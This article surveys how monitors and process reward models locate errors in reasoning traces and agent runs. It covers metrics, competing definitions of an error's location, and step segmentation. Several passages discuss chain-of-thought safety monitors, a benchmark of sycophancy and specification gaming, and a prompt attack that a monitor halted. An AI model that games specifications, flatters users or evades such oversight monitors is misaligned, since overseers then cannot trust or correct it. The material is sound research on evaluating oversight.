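# Scoring where a monitor says reasoning went wrong: step-level error localization by process reward models and other overseers

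## Monitors that name the faulty step

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, and models that work as agents leave a log of the messages they sent and the tools they called. Both kinds of record are called traces, and their steps may be lines of algebra, paragraphs of argument or single tool calls. A monitor is any system, often another language model, that reads a trace and judges it. Some monitors only give a verdict on the whole trace, while others also name the faulty step or steps, and those answers are much harder to grade than a yes or a no.

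In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared two ways of training a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether a solution reached the right final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on individual steps. For the step-level feedback, people marked the steps of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The feedback stopped at the first incorrect step. The process-supervised model was clearly better at picking correct solutions from a set of candidates. The researchers noted that both methods reveal that a flawed solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision reveals where it is.

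### From a judgment to a location

The model that Lightman and colleagues trained this way is a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to give each step of a trace a score for correctness. In the design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call discriminative, the score for step *t* is

r(t) = σ( f(x, s₁, …, sₜ) )

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. (A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then scores it, often by the probability it gives to "yes" as against "no".)

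To locate an error from step scores, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every step below it as faulty. Suppose five steps score 0.97, 0.94, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 flags steps 3 and 5, and a threshold of 0.7 also flags step 4. A threshold of 0.4 flags only step 5, which moves the earliest flagged step from 3 to 5. For two PRMs that return raw scores, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, used the threshold that did best on one subset of their test problems.

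A prompted critic is a general language model instructed to check a solution, and it needs no special training. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes critics that judge the entire trace, critics that give the position of the first erroneous step, and critics that judge a single step given the ones before it. A critic of the second kind typically answers with one paragraph number, or −1 if every step is correct, and this format leaves no room to report a second error.

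Chain-of-thought monitors come from AI safety research rather than mathematics. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines one as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The definition requires only a flag, but many monitors return more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as monitors of physics solutions, asking each to report whether the trace contained an error, the number of the first false step, and a confidence. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reads each step as the target model produces it and returns a flag, an error type, a confidence, an explanation, and a verbatim quote of the faulty fragment, which locates the error more precisely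 than a step number.

Auditors of agent runs face much longer records. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which one early decision causes the failure. It defines failure attribution as identifying that decisive step, roughly the one whose correction would have let the run succeed. Some auditors and benchmarks use something other than a single step. The overview in *SearchAuditor* (2026) includes one benchmark that ties errors to spans of the trace and another in which the auditor must name the responsible agent as well as the step. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the reference label is a set because annotators marked every step that contributed to the failure. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a region of the run calibrated to contain the error at a chosen rate.

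A monitor may report an error's location as a number, a set, a range or a quotation. A scoring rule designed for one of these formats requires converting the others, and how they are converted can determine which monitor scores highest.

### Detection and localization

Detection means determining whether a trace contains an error, and localization means determining which step or steps contain it. The ability to localize errors does not always depend on the ability to detect them, and an experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how far the two abilities can differ.

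Mohammadi wrote a simulated customer-support desk in which a script handles refund requests correctly, then made faulty runs by injecting a single fault at a known step. The test set held 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 297 of the faulty runs and all the clean ones, so its flag doesn't help tell them apart. Yet it named the exact step in 222 of the faulty runs it flagged, far more often than guessing among about six steps would. A judge with 14 billion parameters flagged 257 of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones, which makes it a useful detector. But the 8-billion judge scores higher on the share of all 300 faults that were both flagged and placed on the right step, with 0.740 against 0.723.

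The useless detector, which flags everything, scores slightly higher on localization than the larger judge. Much of the gap comes from a labelling convention. One of the six fault types is an agent stopping too soon. Mohammadi labelled these faults at the last step the agent executed, but the larger judge often named a step beyond the end of the run, where the missing action belonged. On the other five types, the judge located all 209 faults it detected. Even so, a localization score computed only over faulty traces cannot reveal that a monitor flags everything.

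In the opposite, more familiar failure, a monitor correctly detects that a trace contains an error but picks the wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues therefore gave credit for localization only when a monitor flagged a faulty trace and also identified the step labelled as the error.

Some benchmarks leave localization out on purpose. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,505 pairs of responses, one misbehaving and one benign, covering safety violations, sycophancy (bending to a cue or a user's view) and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). They ran 22 language models as monitors and reported each one's miss rate, the share of misbehaving responses it let through, and false alarm rate, the share of benign responses it flagged. Neither rate depends on where in the response the monitor saw a problem. They call the yes-or-no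 format a "deliberate methodological choice to minimize annotation ambiguity". Trustworthy labels are scarce even for whether misbehaviour occurred, and they did not want to add the harder question of where.

Yeadon and colleagues had their physics solutions labelled twice, once by physicists and once through a debate between language models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether an error was present in 79.3% of the traces that both covered. When both sets marked a faulty step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time.

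A side result of AutoMonitor-Bench hints at a drawback of this choice. When monitors had to quote concrete evidence for any misbehaviour they reported, they missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms in that category. The requirement helped little with sycophancy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to misbehaviour that is spread through the response rather than contained in one quotable span. Asking for a location evidently changes the verdict too. The miss and false-alarm rates do not show whether the monitors quoted the right passages.

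### What a location is for

One use of step-level scores is in training. If a twelve-step solution ends in a wrong answer, a reward based on the answer penalises all twelve steps, including any that were correct. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Step-level scores from a PRM are one remedy, because they allow each step to be rewarded or penalised separately. Every step matters for this purpose, since flagging a sound step teaches the model to avoid sound reasoning.

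PRMs are also widely used to choose among candidate solutions, which hardly involves locating errors. Lightman and colleagues multiplied each candidate's step scores together and kept the candidate with the highest product. This method solved 78.2% of their test problems. Multiplication ignores order, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give the same product (0.162) as scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. A PRM may therefore rank solutions very well and still identify the wrong step as faulty.

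Wang and colleagues built a monitor that halts generation at the first step it flags. It identified the correct first unsafe step in 92% of 600 faulty chains. Against an attack that plants corrupted worked examples in the prompt, it cut the attack's success rate on one model from 89% to 0.5%. That drop is weaker evidence of accurate localization than it seems, since a halt at any point before the final answer would have stopped the attack.

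An agent can also repair a failed run by going back and redoing the faulty part. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) argues that detection is worthwhile only if something acts on it. Locating the fault may add only a modest benefit over a plain alarm. In a test in *Agent System Operations* (2026), the localizer found the exact causal step in all 72 faulty runs. Adding it repaired two more runs and shortened execution by 1.24 steps, but the gain in the pass rate was not statistically significant.

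Last, a person may want to review the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list closer review as one possible response to a flag, alongside blocking the output or substituting a safer action. In a run of several hundred steps, knowing roughly where the error is saves the reviewer a lot of reading, even if the monitor is off by one or two steps. But if the monitor picks a step well after the error, a reviewer who reads forward from there will miss it. When the auditor in *TrajAudit* (2026) picked the wrong step of a coding run, 81% of its picks came after the labelled step, and the average delay was 14.5 steps.

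### Precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union

Four standard measures compare the steps a monitor flags with the reference labels, which are the error locations that annotators or a program marked in advance. For example, if the reference labels mark steps 2 and 3 of a six-step trace and a monitor flags steps 3, 4 and 5, the two sets share only step 3.

- Precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty: 1/3, or 0.33.
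- Recall is the share of faulty steps that the monitor flags: 1/2, or 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.40.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of steps in both sets by the number in either. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 are in at least one set, so it is 1/4, or 0.25.

IoU can be computed from F1 as IoU = F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so the two metrics always rank two answers to the same trace the same way. IoU is lower whenever the match is partial. Both metrics can reward a monitor for flagging every step. A monitor that flags all six steps has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.50 and an IoU of 0.33, both higher than the scores of the monitor above.

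The same formulas work for detection if one counts traces instead of steps. For example, the miss rate in AutoMonitor-Bench is one minus recall.

### An example trace and four monitors

A worked example makes it easier to see what each measure rewards. No model wrote the following solution and the four monitors are imaginary, so that a reader can check every score by hand. The problem runs:

A shop buys 30 coats at £50 each and pays £4 a coat for delivery. It raises its usual price of £80 by 25 per cent and sells 10 coats at the raised price. It then takes 25 per cent off the raised price and sells the other 20. How much profit does it make?

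The table lists the solution's twelve steps. A cross marks a faulty step in the reference column and a flagged step in the columns for monitors A to D.

| Step | Text of the solution | Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coats cost 30 × £50 = £1,500. | | | | | |
| 2 | A quarter of £80 is £20, so the raised price is £100. | | | | | |
| 3 | Ten coats at £100 bring in £1,000. | | | | | |
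| 4 | That leaves 30 − 10 = 20 coats for the sale. | | | | | × |
| 5 | A cut of 25 per cent cancels a rise of 25 per cent. | × | × | | × | × |
| 6 | This works at any price, because the two percentages are equal. | × | | × | | × |
| 7 | So the cut removes the £20 that the rise added, and the sale price is £80. | × | | × | × | × |
| 8 | Twenty coats at £80 bring in £1,600. | | | | | × |
| 9 | Takings are £1,000 + £1,600 = £2,600. | | | | | × |
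| 10 | Delivery costs 30 × £4 = £140. | × | | | × | × |
| 11 | Takings less delivery are £2,600 − £140 = £2,460. | | | | | × |
| 12 | The profit is £2,460 − £1,500 = £960. | | | | | × |

The correct profit is £880. Step 5 states a false rule, step 6 defends it and step 7 applies it. A quarter of £100 is £25, so the sale price should be £75. Steps 5 to 7 form one faulty stretch, an unbroken run of steps that the reference labels mark as faulty. Step 10 contains a separate multiplication error (30 × 4 is 120) and would be wrong whatever the coats sold for.

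Steps 8, 9, 11 and 12 are hard to label. Their arithmetic is correct, but they use the wrong sale price, and steps 11 and 12 also use the wrong delivery cost. When Zheng and colleagues built PROCESSBENCH, they thought the correctness of such steps was too debatable to label and asked only for the earliest error. The reference labels here leave these steps unmarked, on the view that a valid inference from a wrong number is not a new mistake, though other annotators would label them differently.

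All four monitors detect that the solution contains an error, so ranking them depends on how well each one locates it. Monitor A flags only the step that introduces the false rule. Monitor B starts one step late, flagging the steps that defend and apply the rule, and misses the delivery slip. Monitor C flags steps from both errors but misses step 6. Monitor D flags every faulty step, along with five that the reference labels don't mark as faulty.

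## What counts as the location of an error

The reference labels on the example trace mark steps 5, 6, 7 and 10. Another careful annotator could have marked step 5 alone, or every step from 5 to 12, without misreading a line of it. Published benchmarks and methods aim at five different targets:

- The first false step is the earliest step that asserts something false or makes an invalid inference. In the example it is step 5.
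- The source of an error is the step that introduced it, while its exposure point is the step where it first becomes visible. A reader who finds the rule in step 5 plausible may notice nothing until step 7, where the rule yields a wrong price. Each error in a trace has its own source, so the wrong delivery cost has its source at step 10.
- The decisive step is the step whose correction would have let the run succeed.
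- The steps that are faulty in themselves are all those that add a mistake of their own, which are the ones the reference labels mark.
- The steps that depend on an error include those that reason correctly from a wrong result, as steps 8, 9, 11 and 12 do. Together with the faulty steps they form an unbroken run from 5 to 12.

The table gives each monitor's F1 over the steps of the example, with step 7 as the exposure point. Each monitor's flags stay the same as the target changes.

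| Target | Labelled steps | A (flags 5) | B (flags 6, 7) | C (flags 5, 7, 10) | D (flags 4 to 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false step | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Exposure point | 7 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Steps faulty in themselves | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Steps that depend on an error | 5 to 12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Each monitor has the best score in one row. Monitor D's score ranges from 0.20 to 0.94 across the rows, even though its flags stay the same. The table has no row for the decisive step because the example contains such a step only under some readings of the definition.

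### Why labels often stop at the first error

The original reasons for labelling only up to the first mistake were practical. Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison between process and outcome supervision, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given process supervision a further advantage. They also wanted to limit the annotators' work. An annotator who judges whether a solution is correct without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway, so recording its position takes little extra effort.

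Zheng and colleagues had a different reason, which was that the correctness of later steps is debatable. In their example, a solution computes x = 2 where the right value is 3, then does valid algebra with the 2, much as step 8 of the coat problem correctly multiplies a wrong price. Asking whether a step is correct combines two questions, whether the inference is valid and whether the conclusion is true. If everything before a step is true, a valid inference gives a true conclusion. After the first error, the two answers can differ, and an annotator has to decide which one counts.

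Stopping at the first error avoids that decision but ignores any later, independent mistake. A monitor gets the same score whether or not it catches the delivery slip at step 10. Yet fixing only the percentage rule would give a profit of £860, which is still £20 too low.

One reply is to label prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is the problem plus the first *t* steps, and Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give it the label

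y(t) = 1 if the first t steps contain an error, and 0 otherwise.

Adding steps cannot remove an error that is already there, so y(t+1) ≥ y(t), and the labels change from 0 to 1 at most once. In the example they are 0 for the first four prefixes and 1 for the other eight. Every prefix has a clear status, including those that end in a valid inference from a wrong number. But the sequence records only the position of the change, so it still doesn't show the slip at step 10. A twelve-step trace has 13 possible sequences of prefix labels, compared with 4,096 possible sets of faulty steps.

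Jia and colleagues devised this for training PRMs. In a popular shortcut for that training, developers have a model continue from each step many times and score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer, which avoids paying annotators. Jia and colleagues object that this score reflects what happens after the step rather than whether the step is correct. A false step that the model usually repairs gets a high score, and a sound step before a difficult passage gets a low one.

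Their own method learns prefix scores from final answers alone. It averaged 40.2 on PROCESSBENCH, which uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions as its score. A PRM built on the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained with labels from such continuations averaged 27.8. The choice of target probably explains only part of the gap, since PQM, another method that needs continuations, reached 38.1.

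### Marking everything that follows from an error

The opposite approach is to label the later steps by a fixed convention. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentProcessBench* for 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. Their annotators gave each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if neutral or exploratory, and −1 if incorrect or harmful. Under their propagation rule, a −1 carries over to every later step that depends on the mistake or is causally related to it. The propagation stops when the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that does not rely on it.

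In the coat problem, the rule marks steps 5 to 12, but it marks step 10 only because that step contains its own slip. If step 10 had correctly given the delivery cost as £120, the rule would have skipped it, since delivery has nothing to do with the percentage rule. The prefix ending at step 10 would still have the label 1. Propagated labels and prefix labels therefore record different things, even though they coincide on this trace.

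Fan and colleagues adopted the rule partly to reduce ambiguity, and two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of the steps. It is hard to tell how much of that agreement is due to the rule. Two annotators who agree on where a cascade begins will usually agree on all the steps inside it, so one shared judgment counts many times. Under the rule, annotators also no longer have to decide whether a valid step from a wrong number is correct, but they have to decide which steps depend on that number, which is difficult too.

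An ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributes, gives some evidence on whether propagation is useful. Fan and colleagues used tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and had three models judge the steps of eight candidate runs per task. They selected one run per task using those judgments and a verdict on each run's outcome, then repeated the selection with each step judged independently.

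| Model judging the steps | Tasks solved with propagation | Tasks solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation can help when the judging model reliably recognises a cascade. But all six percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test used only 53 tasks and that the differences were two, seven and three tasks. The test also measured how well the judgments pick a run. Propagation lowers the score of any run that goes wrong early and never recovers, which is sensible when choosing between runs but doesn't help find the step where the run first went wrong.

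### Where an error starts and where it shows

A monitor that checks steps in order and stops at the first one it rejects will often stop too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical trace about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the immune factors involved, and only step 5 is obviously wrong, because it refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells" (furosemide is a diuretic, and beta cells produce insulin). A verifier that only checked forwards marked step 5 as the error instead of step 2.

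Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), needs no training and prompts a language model to check each step in two directions. In the incoming check, the model judges whether the problem and the accepted earlier steps support the step. In the outgoing check, it judges whether the step is a valid basis for the one that comes next. The final step has no successor and passes the outgoing check automatically. This gives two positions:

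- forward rejection = the first step that fails the incoming check
- exposure point = the first step that fails either check

The exposure point can never come later than forward rejection, because any step that fails the incoming check also fails at least one of the two checks. Wang and colleagues then prove that no rule using only the incoming results can always find the exposure point. Two traces can pass the incoming check at every step, yet step 1 fails the outgoing check in the first trace while no step fails it in the second. The exposure point is then step 1 in the first trace, and the second has none. A rule that uses only the incoming results must give the same answer for both traces, so it is wrong about at least one.

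The proof is correct but doesn't establish very much. The definition of exposure includes failures of the outgoing check, so a rule that ignores those failures was bound to miss some cases. A monitor that reads a trace in order also has more information than a series of pass results. By step 2, it can compare the text of steps 1 and 2. Most importantly, the theorem is about the exposure point. It does not show that either check can find the source, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

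The outgoing check compares only neighbouring steps, and in the diabetes case the trace stays coherent from step 2 until step 5. Applied literally, the check can also reject sound steps. Step 4 of the coat problem, which says 20 coats are left, follows from the problem and doesn't depend on step 3. PRO therefore has a second stage that splits such a pair into smaller units and drops the alarm if the inconsistency disappears.

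In a third stage, PRO looks for the source of the inconsistency. A language model proposes candidate steps from the whole trace, and PRO shortlists up to five, including the exposure point. It rewrites each one, repeats the two checks, and ranks the candidates partly by whether the rewrite removed the inconsistency. In the diabetes case, PRO traced the inconsistency to step 2.

Wang and colleagues tested PRO with four language models, and the results depended a good deal on the material. On 400 school-level solutions from PROCESSBENCH, PRO found the first error in 68.1% to 80.7% of the faulty ones, which was 0 to 5.8 percentage points better than Graph of Verification (GoV), a forward-only method. On 450 medical traces, half of them with a planted error, it beat GoV by 8.4 to 14.7 points, but it also raised more false alarms than GoV with all four models. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40.0%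 of the errors, compared with 27.6% for GoV, but it passed 71.1% of the sound traces as sound, compared with 81.8% for GoV. A monitor can only locate an error in a trace it flags, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more traces.

Results from an arithmetic task whose depth the experimenters could set support the idea better. With Llama-3.3-70B, GoV scored slightly higher than PRO at the smallest size, 99.4 against 98.4. At the largest size, where an error can spread further before it shows, PRO led by 56.5 to 46.6.

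In an ablation with Qwen2.5-32B on PROCESSBENCH, full PRO located 68.1% of errors, and a version without the outgoing check, the refinement or the final ranking located 56.3%. Restoring the check and the refinement but not the ranking lowered this to 44.9%. Better evidence about exposure therefore made localization worse unless the ranking stage then converted it into an estimate of the error's source.

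### The decisive step

For agents, researchers often care less about what was false than about what ruined the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition, which they use for the labels of their benchmark Who&When. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace a mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ′. Then

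step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

and if several steps qualify, the earliest is the label.

Which step counts as decisive depends heavily on how the rest of the run is treated. Zhang and colleagues keep the steps before *t* unchanged and have the later ones "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the decisive step the same as the first mistake in almost any failed run. Everything before the first mistake is sound, the correction fixes the mistake itself, and the adjustment fixes everything afterwards. The run then succeeds, so the first mistake counts as decisive even if it was harmless.

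On a narrower reading, a correction changes only the steps that depend on it, and other mistakes stay in place. The coat problem then has no decisive step, because reaching the right profit of £880 takes both corrections. Correcting only the percentage rule and its consequences gives £860, and correcting only the delivery cost gives £980.

When several agents had made mistakes in a run, the people labelling it had to select the most severe one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective. The most severe mistake may not be the earliest decisive one. Replaying the run from a corrected step would directly test whether that step was decisive, and would also show whether the run has a decisive step at all.

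The literal reading suits a system that discards everything after the located step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built one for models correcting their own reasoning in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The model identifies the first step whose claims cannot be justified from the problem and the earlier steps, and the system returns to the step before it and generates a new continuation. Because the system discards all later steps, it doesn't need to know which of them caused the failure, but someone who wants to change one action and keep the rest of a long run does.

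### Cases that separate the targets

Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators a physics example with two unrelated mistakes. Step 2 starts a body at height 2R instead of the given R, and the solution uses 2R from then on. Step 7 uses a wrong relative displacement, which determines the numerical answer. Their rule labels step 2 as the error because it is the earliest false claim, whatever its effect. They chose this rule to spare annotators a second, less reliable judgment about which mistake mattered most. If the answer depends on the displacement alone, step 7 is the decisive step on the narrower reading, and a monitor that names it would score zero against the label despite finding the mistake that made the answer wrong. Under propagation, the labels would be step 2, every step that uses the wrong height, and step 7.

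Some traces contain an error and still succeed. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 among their 237 physics solutions, and sorted them by what the error did:

- In eight, the model repaired the error or made it in a line of reasoning that it was only exploring.
- In seven, the error concerned a side claim that the question did not ask about.
- In seven, a numerical or algebraic slip left the requested result unchanged.
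- In two, the argument for the correct answer had really failed. One of these models wrongly claimed that certain eigenvalues come in equal pairs. The two values in question are about 11.79 and 11.85, and since the problem only asked how many eigenvalues lie below 14, the count came out right.

Each of the 24 traces has a first false step but no decisive step, because none of them failed. Such traces are common on hard problems. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those to school-level problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

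Repairs also cause trouble for prefix labels, which can never return to 0 after an error. Jia and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning as a graph that links each claim to what it follows from, deleting whatever the model retracts, and labelling only what remains. A repair would then lower the predicted chance of an error, so changes in that prediction between steps would show where the reasoning got worse and where it recovered. This is a conceptual extension that they did not test. Fan and colleagues use a simpler rule, giving +1 to a step that identifies an earlier error and takes suitable corrective action.

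Exploration needs a separate rule, since trying an approach and abandoning it is ordinary problem-solving. Yeadon and colleagues do not count it as an error, but they do count any false claim made along the way, such as faulty algebra that leads the model to reject a good method. Fan and colleagues are more lenient, instructing the models they evaluate that an incorrect statement may get a neutral 0 if nothing later relies on it. Agents often have to try things to learn how an environment works, and the neutral label avoids penalising them for this, although repeating a failed action unchanged usually gets −1. A false remark in an abandoned attempt can therefore be the location of the error under the first scheme but not count as an error under the second.

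Omissions are the hardest errors to locate, because no step in the trace contains them. Suppose a solution to the coat problem gets the sale price right but never mentions delivery. The first false step is the last one, which gives the profit as £2,500 − £1,500 = £1,000, though the solver could have included the delivery cost at any earlier point.

Annotation rules also differ on whether a gap in the reasoning counts as an error before it leads to a false claim. Yeadon and colleagues don't mark a plausible claim as false just because its justification is incomplete. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Samanta and colleagues ask for the first unsupported claim, which can come well before any false one.

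In agent runs, the missing item is often an action, such as checking a customer's claim before acting on it. For agents that stop too soon, Mohammadi's convention places the fault at the last step executed, which at least gives the label a definite position. The counterfactual definition may allow several positions, because an agent that should have verified a claim could have done so at any step before relying on it. Choosing the earliest such step can place the fault where the agent did nothing wrong.

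## What counts as a step

Every target in the last section is a step or a set of steps, so someone has to divide the trace into steps before a monitor's answer can be scored. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) includes this division in its formal definition of a PRM as a function that takes a trace and returns a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a piece of the trace and a reward for that piece. A model that scores only the whole answer also fits this definition, because it treats the whole answer as a single step.

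The reasoning is usually divided into steps before the PRM runs. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a marker follows every step and the PRM returns one score at each marker. The markers therefore fix the number of scores, and the PRM cannot locate an error more precisely than the span between two markers. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) surveyed the definitions of a reasoning step in use and found no consensus, so there is no agreed place to put the markers.

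### Blank lines

The most common rule starts a new step at every blank line. This takes no extra work, since language models already tend to leave blank lines between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) justifies the rule by citing the newline-separated steps that Lightman and colleagues had people label, but acknowledges that "explicit empirical validation of step segmentation strategies remains limited".

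A blank line often doesn't mark the end of a reasoning step. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that one can fall in the middle of a code snippet, a long derivation or a list of cases. Their rule splits the text at a blank line only if the text before it ends a sentence. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, give an example in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step, which leaves a monitor nothing to judge, and the equation it introduces is the next.

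Zheng and colleagues found the same unevenness when they built PROCESSBENCH. Some solutions had many short, incomplete steps, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They replaced all line breaks with spaces and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to put blank lines back without changing the words. It altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, too few to affect the scores much, and they removed those whose final answer had changed. A bigger concern is that the benchmark's steps are tidier than the models' original steps, so a monitor in everyday use will get rougher steps than it was tested on, unless someone reformats its input too.

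A reasonable-looking rule for dividing reasoning into steps can fail on some models' output. In the preregistered study *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) set out to reproduce a finding about how a model's uncertainty over its final answer changes from step to step. Cochran planned to split each chain at blank lines and exclude any with fewer than two usable steps. This rule excluded none of the chains from a distilled DeepSeek model, but 14.0% of those that Mistral-7B wrote for GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

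This happened because the prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the rule required a blank line between steps. A chain that followed the prompt exactly was therefore counted as having a single step. In a sample of 100 Mistral chains, the rule excluded 14, all of which would have had at least two steps if every new line had counted. Cochran calls this a defect in the protocol.

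The mismatch also affected the chains that stayed in the study. Mistral's chains had a median of 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 under the newline rule, while Qwen2.5-7B's had medians of 7 and 25. The study tested whether uncertainty fell at every step, which is easier to satisfy over two or three points than over seven. This partly explains why 69.3% of Mistral's GSM8K chains met the condition, compared with 56.3% of Qwen's.

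Splitting at blank lines has the opposite problem with models trained to reason at length, producing too many short steps. Xiong and colleagues observed that it cuts the traces of most open reasoning models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). In the data of Belkhiter and colleagues, one 14-billion-parameter model averaged 14 steps on GSM8K and 469 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Across three models, the average on GSM8K ranged from 14 to 40 steps.

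### Sentences, cue words and other signals in the text

Splitting the text at every sentence avoids the dependence on layout, but Belkhiter and colleagues object that one step of mathematical reasoning often takes several sentences. The coat problem is unusual in that each of its twelve steps is exactly one sentence.

Another approach splits traces at words that mark a turn in the argument. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, start a new step at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", then merge any fragment shorter than 100 characters. On traces from one 7-billion-parameter model, the resulting steps agreed 91.5% with a division by GPT-5 Mini, though that is only one way to divide the traces. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing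 Complex Reasoning*, take the cue words from data. They split a large collection of traces at blank lines, count which words most often open a block, and split again using the frequent ones.

Splitting a solution at cue words fails when the writer doesn't use them. In the coat solution, only step 7 opens with a cue word, "So". Splitting there would leave just two steps, one covering steps 1 to 6 and the other steps 7 to 12.

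Training can also change how often a model marks its steps. *ExpRL* (2026) splits outputs into steps at "###", a heading mark that appeared in about 98.3% of the original model's outputs. After one kind of training, the number of marks per output collapsed. The cause was apparently a length limit, since the number dropped much less in a run without it.

*PRPO* (2026) cuts reasoning into steps where the model was most uncertain about the next token, keeping a minimum distance between cuts. It avoids written markers, arguing that they generalise poorly to models not trained to produce them. Its method requires access to the model's probabilities, which an outside monitor may not have. Belkhiter and colleagues say such cuts often separate equations that belong together. *PRPO* itself acknowledges that uncertainty can shrink during training, making the method less reliable.

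### Boundaries placed by a language model

A language model can divide a trace by its meaning, but the result depends on the instructions. The prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) requires one step per reasoning action and forbids merging similar steps, so a statement made twice counts as two steps. Xiong and colleagues ask for chunks that each serve a single objective, such as a whole self-contained calculation. Both approaches are valid, but the first prompt should give more steps on most traces.

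Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, use GPT-4o to cut traces written in response to harmful requests into the smallest coherent units, and label each unit by its intent. They preferred it to smaller BERT-based models, which missed subtle shifts in intent. One of their safety measures then adds up a risk value for each unit, weighted by the unit's position:

R = Σ (t/T) · s(t)

where T is the number of units and s(t) is the risk value of unit t. If every unit is openly harmful and has a value of 1, R equals (T + 1)/2. The same harmful text scores 3 when cut into five units and 5.5 when cut into ten. Another of their measures, the share of tokens in harmful units, would be the same for both cuts.

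According to Wang and colleagues, prompted segmentation has two further weaknesses: on long traces the boundaries move from one run to the next, and the model may rewrite the text while dividing it. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, prevent the rewriting. They first split the trace into fragments at sentence ends and line breaks, then have a model decide at each gap whether to insert a step marker. The text stays fixed, but the model can still put a boundary in the wrong place.

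Xiong and colleagues trained models to mark the steps as they write. They had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into steps according to their rules, kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on these. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger, while the number of problems they solved barely changed.

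They also tested whether these steps make better training data for a judge (a model that rates each step). The table gives the average PROCESSBENCH scores of judges with 1.5 billion parameters. Absolute labels count a step as good if any sampled continuation from it reaches the right answer. Relative labels compare the success rate after the step with the rate before it.

| Training method | Labels | Trained on blank-line steps | Trained on self-segmented steps |
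|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Absolute | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Relative | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Absolute | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Relative | 31.0 | 36.2 |

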